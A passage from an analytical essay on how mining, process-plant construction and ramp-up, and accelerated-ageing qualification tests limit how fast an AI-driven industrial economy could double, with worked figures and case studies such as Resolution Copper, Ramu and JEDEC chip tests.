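Water and heat can slow any of these methods. At Woodsmith, a fertiliser mine under construction in England, a machine made its first cut for the service shaft in July 2021, according to International Mining. Mining Weekly's *Woodsmith polyhalite project, UK* reports that the shaft has reached 874 m of a planned 1,600 m and is passing through sandstone full of very salty water. The owner has also deliberately slowed the project, so the shaft's average rate understates how fast the machine can dig.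 Engineers at the Resolution copper project in Arizona have to deal with hot rock and water, according to Hatch's *Resolution Copper Mine*.

### Tunnels, pits, caves and heaps

Canadian mines drove their tunnels at an average of 7.3 m a day in 2001, under 4 m in 2011 and just over 3 m by 2014. *Development in deep, hard rock mines* (Morrison, Akerman and Parsons, 2014) puts the essential work for each advance at about 16 hours, which covers removing broken rock, supporting the roof, drilling holes and loading explosives. Crews lose another eight hours to moving equipment and other delays, so they manage one advance a day. Supporting the roof alone takes at least eight hours in mines more than 2 km deep.

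Morrison and colleagues propose a protective canopy that would let some crews drill at the front of a tunnel while others support the roof behind them. In a simulation that combined the canopy with better explosives and continuous rock removal, the time to dig a 5 km tunnel to a new ore body fell from about 1,600 days to 740, or to 580 for a narrower tunnel. The group was developing the canopy itself and ran the simulation before any field trials.

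A tunnel-boring machine is faster where the rock suits it. According to GeoDrilling International, one at Woodsmith bored 25.8 km in about four and a half years, or nearly 16 m a day. At that rate the 5 km tunnel would take less than a year, plus the time to build and deliver the machine.

A mine's tunnels branch, unlike a shaft, so crews can work on many branches at once. Agnico Eagle aims to drive 2,000 m of tunnel a month across Odyssey. At the Canadian average of about 3 m a day per face, that would take about twenty working faces.

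In an open pit, miners must first strip the overburden, the soil and rock above the ore. Adding shovels and trucks speeds this up until the pit has no room for more. Miners dig down in steps 10 to 15 m high, and they have to drill, blast and clear part of each step before they can start the next. A large pit rarely deepens by much more than 100 m a year, so ore 200 m down takes about two years to reach.

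Block caving, the method planned for Resolution, needs the longest preparation. Miners dig tunnels beneath the ore and blast out a wide, flat slot called the undercut. Once the slot is wide enough, the ore above it collapses under its own weight, and machines collect it through funnels below. Miners can't remove the ore much faster than the rock above breaks, because that would open a cavity whose roof could fall all at once.

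Hatch gives Resolution's planned output as up to 115,000 tonnes of ore a day. If miners lower the ore by 0.2 m a day, a plausible rate, each square metre of cave yields about half a tonne a day. At that rate, the mine needs about 210,000 square metres of cave to reach its planned output. Miners undercutting 3,000 square metres a month would take about six years to prepare that area, though they could sell ore from the first part long before then. The Oyu Tolgoi cave in Mongolia has a similar schedule. Its owners began undercutting in January 2022, started production in March 2023 and planned to reach full output in 2028.

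Some ores then spend months in a heap. The operator piles crushed rock on a waterproof sheet and drips acid over it to dissolve copper, or cyanide to dissolve gold. The liquid has to diffuse into each stone and out again, so the thickness rule applies. With a diffusivity of a hundred-thousandth of a square millimetre per second, which is reasonable for dense rock, a stone 20 mm across takes about four months and a 10 mm stone takes one. Very fine ore clogs the heap, so operators who want the metal within a day or two have to grind the ore in expensive mills and stir it in tanks.

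### Forty years or four

Prospectors discovered the Resolution deposit in 1995. Its owners sank one shaft to 2,116 m between 2008 and 2014, and in 2025 they finished deepening an older one from 1,463 to 2,103 m for $200 million (Webb 2025, *Resolution Copper completes $200m deepening of historic shaft*). The mine is still not producing. Native American tribes consider the site sacred, and federal agencies have withdrawn or paused permits. In March 2026 a court cleared the necessary land transfer and the project's environmental statement was approved, but state permits were still pending. Manalo reports that production may not start until the mid-2030s, about 40 years after discovery.

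The Nova nickel mine in Western Australia went from discovery in July 2012 to its first concentrate in October 2016. Kakula, a rich copper deposit in the Democratic Republic of Congo, was discovered in 2016 and began production in May 2021, and its owners opened large extensions to the plant in 2022 and 2024. These are favourable cases, since both mines reached their ore by ramp and Kakula's owners already had a team exploring nearby, but they suggest that exploration and studies don't have to take 12 years.

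### Lithium without ponds

In the deserts of South America, lithium producers pump brine (salty groundwater) into ponds and let the sun evaporate most of the water, which takes a year or more. Producers are trying to replace this with a step that takes hours. The evaporation time is roughly the depth of the brine divided by the evaporation rate, so a pond 1.5 m deep that loses 4 mm a day takes just over a year. Shallower ponds would be quicker and need no more land for the same output, but the salt that settles on the bottom would fill them sooner.

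In the most common form of direct extraction, the producer pumps brine through beads that capture lithium and leave most other salts in the brine, then washes the lithium out with water. This takes hours and can recover most of the lithium, while ponds often lose about half. The solution is dilute, so the plant still has to concentrate and purify it. Direct extraction also uses electricity and fresh water, which is scarce in a desert. Beads that work in one brine may work poorly in another.

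A plant at Hombre Muerto in Argentina has used the beads since the late 1990s, alongside ponds. Running a large plant without ponds has been harder. The French company Eramet produced its first lithium carbonate at Centenario, also in Argentina, in December 2024. The plant's design capacity is 24,000 tonnes a year, but in mid-2025 Eramet roughly halved its target for that year, to between 4,000 and 7,000 tonnes.

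Most of the time needed to open a site remains even with faster extraction. The mining company Rio Tinto approved a 60,000-tonne direct-extraction project at Rincon, in the same region, in December 2024. It planned to start production in 2028 and reach full capacity three years later. Removing the ponds therefore saves about a year out of several, which would still be very valuable to an industry that doubled every year.

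### Eight times as many mines

Readers of Davidson and Hadshar's article debated in the comments whether mines would hold back a robot industry. One critic wrote that exploration and feasibility studies take more than a decade, planning and permits 1.8 years, and construction and start-up 2.6 years, all far slower than the growth the article describes. Davidson asked how much of this time was due to bureaucracy, and how much faster the work would go if robots did it day and night at ten times the cost. Davidson also argued that even if a mine had to take three years to build, the industry could double every year as long as each three-year cycle multiplied the number of mines by eight.

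The arithmetic is right, since three doublings make eight, and the delay equation allows an industry to double faster than its slowest component. How much capital this ties up depends on mining's share of the total. Binder puts mining at about 1% of output, but its share of capital may be higher. *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates that growth would fall by about 1.4% if metal mines needed twice as much capital, and by about 3% if all mining except oil and gas did. Doubling the cost of something that makes up 3% of capital raises the total by 3%, so these figures are roughly each group's share of capital.

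If builders spread their spending evenly over b years, the investment that mines need rises by a factor of

(e^(rb) − 1)/(rb)

If an industry doubles every year and a mine takes three years to build, this is 7/2.08, or about 3.4. The table gives the share of all investment that would go into mines.

| Doubling time | Growth in mines over three years | Share of investment, if mines are 1% of capital | Share of investment, if mines are 3% of capital |
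|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2.8 times | 2% | 5% |
| 1 year | 8 times | 3% | 9% |
| 6 months | 64 times | 13% | 32% |
| 4 months | 512 times | 45% | 72% |

With industry doubling every year, unfinished mines would tie up capital equal to 2.4% of all capital in service if mines are 1% of capital, or 7% if they are 3%. The delay would add nine to 24 days to the doubling time. Davidson's reply therefore holds at this growth rate, but it is much weaker for an industry that doubles every four months.

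The reply also assumes that somebody starts the mines three years before the industry needs them. Suppose mine owners expect the industry to double every two years, but it doubles every year. After three years they have 2.8 times as many mines, but the industry needs eight times as many, so they can supply only about a third of the demand. Starting twice as many mines as the forecast requires would be fairly cheap insurance at these growth rates. But mine owners today are wary of overbuilding because a glut lowers prices, so someone would have to persuade or pay them to start the extra mines.

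Opening mines quickly also depends on having deposits that are already known. If every mine had to begin with a discovery 16 years earlier, an industry that doubled yearly would have to start about 65,000 mines for every one that opened. Leaving out exploration is reasonable for iron and aluminium, which are abundant, but copper is scarcer. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that people have mined about 800 million tonnes of copper in all of history, nearly all of it still in use, and that reserves are 980 million tonnes, enough to double the amount in use about once. All identified resources, 2.1 billion tonnes, would allow almost two doublings, and including undiscovered deposits would allow only about three.

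Poorer ore would also make the capital cost of copper mines two to three times as high over the first several doublings. Aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, though cables would be thicker and motors about 1.3 times as large, so copper is unlikely to stop growth. An industry that still needed more copper would have to explore much faster than companies do now. According to S&P Global's *World Exploration Trends 2026* (2026), exploration spending fell for a third year in 2025, to $12.4 billion, and the share spent looking for deposits in new areas was the lowest on record.

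The reply is weakest at the start, because mining companies are now building only enough mines for slow growth. US mines run at about 85% of capacity, so running them at full capacity would raise output by less than a fifth. At the present rate of about 23 million tonnes a year, mining another 800 million tonnes of copper would take 35 years.

A small robot industry could avoid this problem for a while by outbidding builders and carmakers for metal. It would need a lot of it. Primary metals make up 6.7% of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy, compared with 0.6% in the US today, though the increase for the world would be smaller because the US imports much of its metal. The robot industry could probably double several times on metal diverted from other uses, which may give miners the three years they need if they begin at once.

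## Building, starting and ramping up a process plant

Turning ore into metal requires a plant, and a new plant rarely reaches full output as soon as it is built. Construction runs from excavation to installed equipment. In commissioning, engineers test the equipment and then feed in the first material. Ramp-up lasts from first output until the plant reaches nameplate capacity, the output its designers intended. For *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*, a study for the American research institute RAND, Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981) collected data on 44 plants that chemical, oil and minerals companies had built in North America. On average, the companies spent 14 months defining each project and 20 on detailed engineering, then 24 on construction and seven on start-up.

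### Fast builds and what was already there

Most factories take one to two years to build. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, built in 168 days, as an example of the best current practice. The 168 days leave out some of the work, since Tesla broke ground in January 2019 and began trial production in October, more than nine months later. The local government also sped up permits and power lines, and Tesla was already making the same car in California.

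The AI company xAI took 122 days in 2024 to get the first 100,000 processors of its Colossus data centre running in Memphis. It moved into an empty appliance factory, so it did not have to wait for foundations, walls or a roof. It brought in mobile gas turbines because the local grid could not yet supply enough power, and the processors came from production lines that were already running.

Chip fabs take much longer. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC broke ground on a large fab in Tainan in January 2018 and started volume production there in the second quarter of 2020. Its first fab in Arizona took from April 2021 to the end of 2024, although it uses a process TSMC was already running in Taiwan. TSMC blamed part of the delay on a shortage of workers who knew how to install the equipment.

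| Project | Time | What was already in place |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus, first phase | 4 months | The building |
| Tesla Shanghai, to trial production | 9–10 months | A proven car and production method |
| Ordinary factory | 1–2 years | Varies |
| TSMC in Tainan, to volume production | About 27 months | Experienced crews and suppliers nearby |
| TSMC in Arizona, to volume production | About 43 months | A proven chip process |

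Physics can't explain the 16-month gap between the two fabs or the gap between Chinese and Western factories. It probably explains more of the 27 months in Tainan, because a fab needs a very clean, vibration-free building with pipes for gases, chemicals and ultrapure water, and crews can install most of the machines only once the clean room is ready.

A crew that works 45 hours a week uses only about a quarter of the hours available. If labour were the only limit, working day and night would cut a two-year job to just over six months. *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggests three to six months for robot crews. Vernon, in *Rapid Construction Techniques*, describes a competition in which a team built a house in under three hours, after months of planning and with many workers waiting to do a few minutes of work. Vernon thinks a hundred robots could build most houses in a day, since a house takes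 1,500 to 5,000 hours of work. A house at the upper end would take them two days, even if no robot ever had to wait for another. A process plant has more steps that depend on each other, and its foundations have to harden, so its construction time probably can't be cut by anything like the same factor.

Equipment can also delay a plant. Standard machines arrive within weeks, but specialised ones can take more than a year. If the building takes six months and a large pressure vessel takes twelve, the owner has to order the vessel six months before excavation starts. Ordering that early is risky with a new design, because engineers may still change the vessel's size. With a proven design, a builder can order the specialised equipment before choosing a site, or keep a few pieces in stock.

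### The memory shortage of 2026

Memory chips are scarce in 2026 because demand from AI data centres has outgrown what fabs can make, and new fabs take time to build and start up. The Korean memory maker SK Hynix, for example, decided to build its M15X fab in April 2024, opened the clean room in October 2025 and planned mass production for 2026. Construction therefore took about 18 months, on a site where the company already had a fab. Installing machines, tuning them and making the first chips took most of the remaining time.

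Part of the lag came before construction. High-bandwidth memory for AI processors was already running short in 2023, but memory makers were losing money on ordinary chips and had cut their investment. From mid-2023 to mid-2026, about ten months passed before the decision to build, construction took 18, and equipment and first production took the last eight or so. Construction was about half the lag in this case, though other fabs will differ. A maker that had expected the demand could have avoided most of the shortage without building any faster.

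### Pressure tests and cold runs

Commissioning a process plant follows a fixed order, set out in *Part 3 The Ramp up Series Beyond the Curves* (2026) by Hatch, an engineering firm that sells this kind of work. Inspectors first check that crews have installed everything as designed, and test pipes under pressure and wiring for faults. Electricians then switch on each motor, valve and sensor separately. Next, operators run whole systems with water, air or nitrogen to see whether the controls and safety cut-outs work before anything hot or poisonous enters the plant. Finally, they feed in the real material and raise the output in steps.

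Many of these tests are quick. To test a pipe, a crew fills it with water and raises the pressure to perhaps one and a half times the design pressure. Water barely compresses, so it stores little energy, and a weak joint leaks instead of exploding. Each test takes hours, and crews can test many separate systems at once. But they can't run a system before its parts work, so the stages have to happen in order.

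Rushing these stages means that faults show up later, when they can do more harm. A reversed sensor is a nuisance when a tank holds water, but it can destroy equipment or injure people once the tank holds hot acid. Hatch compares two hypothetical projects, in which the hurried one ramps up much more slowly than the careful one. The comparison illustrates the argument but does not test it.

### Drying and heating furnace linings

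Furnaces need a lining of refractory, a material that withstands great heat. Builders often cast it like concrete, with about 5% to 7% water. Some of this water stays in the pores and some becomes part of the hardened cement. If the lining heats too fast, the water turns to steam before it can escape. Trapped steam has a pressure of about 1.6 megapascals at 200 °C and 4 megapascals at 250 °C, which is enough to blow pieces off a fresh lining.

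Operators therefore heat a thick lining by perhaps 15 to 30 °C an hour and hold it at several temperatures while the water escapes. This usually takes two to four days. Manufacturers can shorten the heating by mixing fine plastic fibres into the lining, which melt at about 165 °C and leave channels for the steam.

Coke ovens, which bake coal into fuel for blast furnaces, take about two months, and sometimes three, to heat for the first time. Their walls are made of silica brick, which is strong when hot but expands by about 1.2% as it heats, so an oven 16 m long grows by about 19 cm. The brick expands mostly below 600 °C, and some of its crystals change form and expand abruptly between about 200 and 270 °C. Operators commonly limit the expansion to about 0.03% a day so that the whole structure can slide and settle without cracks opening. At that rate the expansion takes 40 days, after a week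 or two of drying.

This is so slow because the top, bottom and ends of a very large brick structure heat at different rates, and they all have to expand together. If they don't, cracks form and leak gas for the rest of the oven's life, which can be decades. Heat flow through the brick isn't the limit, because by the thickness rule heat reaches the middle of a wall 100 mm thick in about an hour.

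Glass furnaces are smaller but have a similar problem, because their roofs are silica. Heating one usually takes one to two weeks, and filling it with molten glass takes some days more. Operators then keep it hot for ten years or more, because cooling would crack it.

If every plant in an industry had to wait 60 days for its furnace to heat up after everything else was finished, the doubling time would rise by about a month, assuming k = 1 and an existing half-year delay. The real effect would be smaller, because few plants contain coke ovens and builders can heat the ovens while they finish the rest of the works. Redesign could also shorten or avoid the wait. Fused silica bricks hardly expand, so crews use them to repair ovens that are still hot. Steelmakers can also avoid coke by reducing ore with gas and melting the iron in an electric furnace.

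### McNulty's curves

In 1998, the metallurgist Terry McNulty compared 41 metallurgical and chemical plants, plotting each plant's output as a share of design capacity against time since commissioning. The plants fell into four groups, Series 1 to 4, each with its own average curve. As the curves are usually drawn, Series 1 gets close to design capacity in a year or so, while Series 4 is still at about half after three years. Hatch's *The Ramp up Series Beyond the Curves* (2025), written with McNulty, lists the traits behind each curve.

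| Curve | Typical traits |
|---|---|
| Series 1 | Mature technology, full pilot tests, experienced supervisors |
| Series 2 | At least one weakness, such as prototype equipment, incomplete pilot tests or severe heat, pressure or corrosion |
| Series 3 | Also some of: very limited pilot tests, poorly understood feed, serious design flaws, rushed engineering and construction |
| Series 4 | Also further problems, such as prototypes in two or more critical steps or chemistry that nobody understands |

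About half of the roughly 140 plants that McNulty had examined by 2025 followed Series 1. Hatch's *Part 5 The ramp up series Beyond the curves* (2026), which counts more than 150 plants, says that a quarter of ramp-ups still fail. *McNulty Curves*, by MacKinnon, Mackey and McNulty, reports that the explanations for success and failure have stayed the same in every update since 1998.

Rushed engineering and construction are on the list of traits of the slower plants, which should worry an industry trying to grow quickly. But hindsight may have shaped the list, because once a plant has failed, it is easy to conclude that its owners had not understood the chemistry. New technology alone does not make a plant fail. Hatch reports that some novel plants started well after thorough testing, while some conventional ones failed because their owners neglected practical matters such as staffing the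 start-up. A plant can need about three times as many operators and maintenance workers during ramp-up as later, and abundant robot labour could help meet that need.

### What predicted a bad start in the RAND study

Merrow and colleagues looked for predictors that planners could measure early. They had output figures for 43 of their 44 plants and focused mainly on months 7 to 12, when the usual early problems should be over. Companies had planned for start-up to take about three and a half months on average, but it took twice as long. The plants averaged about 40% of design capacity in the first three months and 72% in months 7 to 12. Nearly a quarter were still producing at 50% of design capacity or less in that later period, and companies later permanently lowered the rated capacity of many of these.

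Size and cost made no difference, and newer plants did no better than older ones. Four things together accounted for 90% of the variation:

output in months 7–12 (% of design) = 86 − 9.7N + 0.33B − 4.1W − 18S

N is the number of process steps that nobody had used commercially before. B is the percentage of the plant's heat and mass balance equations that came from existing plants. Engineers use these equations to calculate how much energy and material flows through each step and to size the equipment. W rates how hard waste was to handle during development, from 0 to 5, and S is 1 if the plant mainly processes solids and 0 otherwise.

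For a solids plant with two new steps, a quarter of its balances known and a waste rating of 2, the formula gives 48%. For an exact copy of a plant that already works, N and W are zero and B is 100, so the formula gives 101%. The typical error is about nine points, so 101% means only that the copy should work as designed. The nine plants in the sample with no new steps averaged 94%, compared with 66% for the others.

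The study gives a plausible reason why B matters separately from N. If the last of ten steps is new, engineers can calculate nearly everything before it from experience. If the first step is new, they have to guess what will flow into the other nine, and some of the equipment may turn out to be the wrong size.

Plants that process solids averaged 49%, compared with 84% for liquids and gases. About a quarter of their balances came from earlier plants. Merrow and colleagues suspect that engineers understand solids much less well than liquids and gases. Powders and wet ores clog, stick and wear equipment in ways that are hard to calculate. This matters for an industry that copies itself because ore, cement and most metals begin as solids.

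The 90% figure is probably too high, because the researchers chose the best four predictors from a long list and tested them on the same plants. The difference between plants with and without new steps is simpler and more convincing. Other industries had similar trouble. *Prediction of Plant Startup Progress, Duration, and Lost Capacity* (1981), a study of continuous steel casting plants, reports that six-year start-ups were not unusual for machine-intensive plants with new processes.

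### Nickel plants that copied one another

High-pressure acid leaching extracts nickel from laterite, a soft, weathered ore. Operators mix the ore with sulphuric acid in a titanium-lined vessel about 40 m long, at 240 to 270 °C and 33 to 55 times atmospheric pressure. This dissolves up to 96% of the nickel in about an hour, but some plants have taken years to work properly.

In a keynote in ALTA Metallurgical Services' *Proceedings of ALTA 2024 Nickel-Cobalt-Copper Sessions* (2024), metallurgists at Indonesia's Institut Teknologi Bandung rate the ramp-up of 12 plants and expansions, including those below.

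| Plant | Country | Year | Capacity (tonnes of nickel a year) | Ramp-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coral Bay, line 1 | Philippines | 2004 | 10,000 | Fast |
| Ravensthorpe | Australia | 2008 | 50,000 | Slow |
| Ramu | Papua New Guinea | 2011 | 31,150 | Slow |
| Goro | New Caledonia | 2012 | 60,000 | Very slow |
| Taganito | Philippines | 2013 | 36,000 | Fast |
| Halmahera Persada Lygend, phase 1 | Indonesia | 2021 | 35,574 | Very fast |
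| Huayue | Indonesia | 2022 | 55,655 | Very fast |

Durrant, an analyst at Wood Mackenzie, says in *The Rise and Rise of Indonesian HPAL* that the new Indonesian plants reached capacity in under 12 months, compared with an average of five years in the West. Durrant attributes this mainly to what Chinese engineers had learned at the Ramu plant, which took six years to reach design capacity. ENFI, the Chinese firm that designed Ramu, then used a very similar layout for the Lygend plant on the island of Obi, which reached capacity in 12 months. Ramu produced 33,007 tonnes of nickel in 2025, about 6% above its design capacity, according to SMM's *Nickel 28 Reports Ramu MHP Output of 33,007t Ni in FY2025*.

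The drop from six years to one suggests that five sixths of Ramu's ramp-up was spent learning things a copy would not have to relearn. That share is probably too high, because the copies had other advantages. They stood in or beside industrial sites that already had power, ports, workers and a supply of ore. Their ore may also have been easier to process. The leaching ore on Obi is about 15% silica, compared with 42% at Murrin Murrin, an early Australian plant that The Assay's *The Great Laterite Challenge* lists as running well below its intended capacity. The Murrin Murrin ore also contains two and a half times as much magnesium, which uses up acid.

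The Philippine plants are another reason for caution. Coral Bay started up fast in 2004, long before anyone could have learned from Ramu, so not every early plant using the technology started slowly. Its first line was small, but a Turkish plant of the same size started up slowly. Copying a good design clearly helped a great deal in Indonesia, but a careful owner with suitable ore could do well without it.

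Copying saved less time before start-up. In October 2018 a group of companies announced that another Indonesian plant, QMB, would cost $700 million and be running in 2019. It was still being commissioned in 2022, and the Bandung metallurgists put its cost at $998 million. Durrant blames Covid-19 and the government's refusal to let the companies dump waste in the deep sea, which forced them to find a site on land.

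### What a slow ramp-up does to growth

A plant in ramp-up is a partly productive machine. If its output rises evenly from zero to full over m years, the delay equation becomes

r = k × e^(−rτ) × (1 − e^(−rm))/(rm)

where τ is the delay before first output. For short ramp-ups the last factor acts like an extra delay of m/2. With k = 1 and a half-year delay, the industry doubles every 0.99 years if plants reach full output at once. A one-year ramp-up raises this to 1.21 years, and a six-year one to 1.98. An industry made entirely of plants like Ramu would therefore take twice as long to double, even if it could build each of them in a year.

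A plant that never reaches its design capacity slows replication by lowering k. If every plant settled at half its intended output, k would fall from 1 to 0.5 and the doubling time would rise from 0.99 to 1.70 years. Owners can sometimes fix such plants by replacing undersized equipment, but Merrow and colleagues found that this usually takes a lot of extra capital.

### The hundredth identical plant

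The shortest times in the RAND sample give some idea of how long a copy might take, though they probably come from different plants, many of them small and simple.

| Stage | Average | Shortest | What a copy still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 25 months | None | Tests of any new feed |
| Project definition | 14 months | None | A survey of the site |
| Engineering | 20 months | 4 months | Foundations and connections to suit the site |
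| Construction | 24 months | 4 months | Digging, curing, assembly |
| Start-up | 7 months | 1 month | Tests, first heating, adjustment |

The averages add up to seven and a half years and the shortest times to nine months. Most of the difference is in work that a copy can reuse: research, drawings, control software, operating procedures and a list of suppliers who can deliver. Construction also gets faster as crews repeat it, but only down to the time that excavation, concrete hardening and assembly take in sequence. Commissioning time shrinks least, because repetition doesn't reduce how much a coke oven expands when heated, and any new pipe can have a bad weld, so each plant needs its own tests.

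Process plants are also rarely identical. A chip fab can buy the same pure silicon anywhere, but an ore plant has to suit its deposit. The hundredth nickel plant may have to use a kind of ore that none of the first 99 processed, in which case some of the learning has to start again.

Learning from a new plant takes time, and the delay matters more when an industry is growing fast. The designers of the Obi plant could use lessons from Ramu because Ramu had already been running for years. In an industry that doubled every year, owners who did not wait for such lessons would build 63 more plants of the same design during the first plant's six-year ramp-up, all with the same faults. They could instead wait, test several versions at once in small pilot plants, or expand with older designs that already work. Mostly copying proven plants avoids the problem but slows the adoption of better processes.

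## Qualification tests and accelerated ageing

Before manufacturers rely on a new chip, solar module or steel, they test samples to see whether it will last. This testing, called qualification, mainly delays design changes. Builders who copy a proven plant can reuse most of the test results, so qualification adds little to the delay τ in the growth equation. But qualification does limit how often designers can improve the machines being copied, and therefore how fast k can rise.

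Parallel testing helps only partly, because designers want the results from one generation before they settle the next. Suppose design quality is normally distributed and a company can test 100 designs. If it tests them all at once, the best will on average be 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Testing 1,000 at once would raise that to only 3.2. If the company instead tests ten at a time and bases each round on the previous winner, ten rounds gain about 15 standard deviations, provided the designs vary as much in every round, but the testing takes ten times as long.

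### A thousand hours at 125 °C

Chipmakers speed up ageing with heat. *Stress-Test-Driven Qualification of Integrated Circuits* (2009), from the chip industry's standards body, JEDEC, calls for testing 77 chips from each of three production lots. The chips run for 1,000 hours, about six weeks, at 125 °C or more and at their highest rated voltage, and none may fail.

The acceleration factor is the number of hours of normal service that one hour of the test stands for. Engineers calculate it with the same Arrhenius formula that builders use for curing concrete:

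factor = e^((E/k_B) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test))

E now belongs to the process that causes the failure. It is in electronvolts (eV), so Boltzmann's constant k_B, 0.00008617 eV per kelvin, replaces the gas constant. For a typical E of 0.7 eV and a chip that normally runs at 55 °C (328 K), a test at 125 °C (398 K) gives

factor = e^(8,123 × (0.003049 − 0.002513)) ≈ 78

so 1,000 hours stand for 78,000, or nearly nine years. The result depends heavily on E:

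| Activation energy | Acceleration factor | Service that 1,000 hours stand for |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 eV | 22 | 2.6 years |
| 0.7 eV | 78 | 8.9 years |
| 0.9 eV | 270 | 31 years |

Chips can fail in several ways, each with its own activation energy, so the same six weeks of testing at high temperature may simulate 31 years of one kind of wear and under three years of another. JEDEC therefore warns that passing the test does not prove a chip will last as long as its users need. Raising the voltage speeds up some failures further.

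Testing more chips gives a better estimate of how many will fail within the period the test covers, but it doesn't lengthen that period. If 1% of chips would fail during the test, all 231 samples would still survive about one time in ten. A larger sample would reduce that risk but wouldn't reveal wear that begins in year 20.

A copied fab can't skip the test entirely, because JEDEC asks for samples from the site that will make the product. But the test can run while the fab is ramping up, and a new chip that closely resembles a qualified one may need samples from only one lot. Testing a new generation of AI accelerators takes six weeks, after about five months of manufacturing. If designers have to wait for one generation's results before starting the next, they can complete fewer than two generations a year, even if design takes no time.

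### When a hotter test finds the wrong failure

The formula assumes that the same process causes failure at both temperatures. Suppose that a chip can fail in two ways, with invented but plausible numbers:

| | Activation energy | Life at 125 °C | Life at 55 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure A | 0.9 eV | 2,000 hours | 61 years |
| Failure B | 0.5 eV | 5,000 hours | 13 years |

In the test, failure A stops every chip after 2,000 hours. An engineer who measures failure A's activation energy correctly will predict a life of 61 years, but in service failure B stops the chips after 13 years. A second test at 105 °C would not reveal the mistake, because failure A comes first at any temperature above about 96 °C.

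Heat can also cause failures that would never occur in service, or prevent ones that would. JEDEC gives an example of each. Storing chips at too high a temperature can open tiny holes where two metals diffuse into each other at different speeds. Above 180 °C, heat can suppress stress migration, in which mechanical stress slowly moves metal atoms and can break a wire. In its 2022 edition, JEDEC still advises against the standard conditions where engineers suspect a new kind of failure or one caused by the test itself. They should first study how the failure depends on stress, which takes more rounds of testing. A radically new design is therefore likely to need the longest tests.

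Engineers can save a lot of testing time when they understand the failure well. In JEDEC's *Highly Accelerated Temperature and Humidity Stress Test (HAST)*, 96 hours at 130 °C are equivalent to at least 1,000 hours at 85 °C, both at 85% humidity. This applies only to parts that absorb, within a day, all the moisture they can hold, because moisture in thicker parts takes longer to reach the places it could damage.

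### Solar modules that passed and then failed

Solar modules must pass two ageing tests, among others, to be certified under the international standard IEC 61215. In the damp-heat test, a module spends 1,000 hours at 85 °C and 85% humidity. In the thermal-cycling test, another module goes through 200 cycles between −40 and 85 °C. The standard limits heating and cooling to 100 °C an hour, so each cycle takes nearly three hours and the whole test at least three and a half weeks.

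For thermal cycling, engineers use the Coffin–Manson rule, under which the number of cycles a joint survives is inversely proportional to a power of the temperature swing. With a power of 2, which is typical of solder, one test cycle with a 125 °C swing does as much damage as (125/40)² ≈ 9.8 daily swings of 40 °C. The 200 cycles therefore equal about five years of daily swings. Simulating the 25 years that manufacturers commonly guarantee would take about 930 cycles, or nearly four months.

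For damp heat, engineers multiply the Arrhenius factor by the ratio of test humidity to service humidity, raised to a power. With an exponent of 2.7 and an activation energy of 0.79 eV, values originally fitted to plastic-packaged chips, 1,000 hours of testing are equivalent to about seven years at 45 °C and 60% humidity. This is only a rough guide for a solar module, which contains different plastics and is also exposed to sunlight.

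Some modules have failed in ways the standard tests did not reveal. Kiwa PVEL, a laboratory that sells longer tests, reports that moisture corroded the cells in every module at a site in Taiwan. The laboratory had seen similar corrosion in its extended damp-heat tests, but says such corrosion may not appear within 1,000 hours. A longer test would probably have caught this failure.

The backsheet is the plastic layer that protects the rear of a solar module. Many polyamide backsheets made in the early 2010s passed certification and then cracked outdoors. Researchers have since applied several stresses together and reproduced some field failures that standard tests could not. Standard tests miss these failures because they apply stresses separately, whereas outdoors one stress may weaken the plastic and another may crack it.

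Kiwa's *Backsheet Durability Sequence* begins with 200 hours of damp heat. Three rounds follow, each with ultraviolet exposure, 50 thermal cycles and ten humidity-freeze cycles. If each humidity-freeze cycle takes a day, the sequence takes about eight weeks plus the time under ultraviolet lamps. The same module has to go through the stages one after another, so extra test chambers can't shorten the sequence.

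### Steel pipes at 600 °C

Creep is the slow stretching of a metal under load at high temperature, which eventually breaks the part. It limits the life of steam pipes and turbine blades. Designers often want 100,000 hours of service, which is more than 11 years, so they test samples at higher temperatures and extrapolate with the Larson–Miller parameter:

P = T × (log₁₀ t + C)

T is the temperature in kelvin, t the time to rupture in hours and C a constant for the material. At a given stress, P is the same at every temperature, so a short test at high temperature predicts a long life at a lower one.

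Yaguchi, Kanai and Tamura (2025), in *Temperature dependence of creep rupture life of long-term serviced Grade 91 steel*, found that C ranged from 16 to 21 in welded joints of a steel widely used in modern power stations. A joint that breaks after 5,000 hours (seven months) at 650 °C would last 67,000 hours at 600 °C if C is 16 and 130,000 hours if C is 21. In this example, the value of C determines whether the joint reaches 100,000 hours, although Yaguchi and colleagues consider the effect of such variation modest.

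Older design codes overestimated the long-term strength of some steels used in steam pipes. This was the main reason welded joints leaked after about 65,000 hours in Grade 91 pipes and about 33,000 hours in pipes made of a related steel, Grade 122. Since 2005, Japanese laboratories and companies have re-evaluated these steels about every five years, lowering the permitted stress each time.

The errors arose partly because the steel changes over tens of thousands of hours, as new brittle particles form and the fine structure that gives it strength coarsens. Yaguchi and colleagues cite an analysis of another related steel, Grade 92, in which the activation energy for creep differed by more than a factor of two between short and long tests. *Creep rupture strength and ductility of Gr. 92 steel* compares 14 batches of that steel and finds that their strengths differ especially beyond 10,000 hours.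 A one-year test could therefore have missed much of the difference between good and bad batches.

More tests of the same length would not have solved this. By 1994, a worldwide dataset on Grade 91 contained about 14 million hours (1,600 years) of combined testing. To get data under real service conditions, Yaguchi and colleagues cut samples from pipes that had been in use for up to 148,000 hours. In two of the pipes, remaining life increased less as temperature fell than Japan's standard curve predicts, while a third pipe followed the curve closely.

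A designer in a hurry can run the pipe cooler instead of waiting for better data. By the Larson–Miller rule, a joint that lasts 100,000 hours at 600 °C would last four to six times as long at 575 °C. The power station would be slightly less efficient, but the designer would have a large margin for error.

### Predicting a battery's life from its first cycles

Manufacturers usually measure how many charging cycles a battery lasts by charging and discharging samples until they wear out, which takes months or years. This is partly why the formation recipes discussed earlier are hard to improve. If early measurements are enough to predict how a cell will age, manufacturers could shorten the wait.

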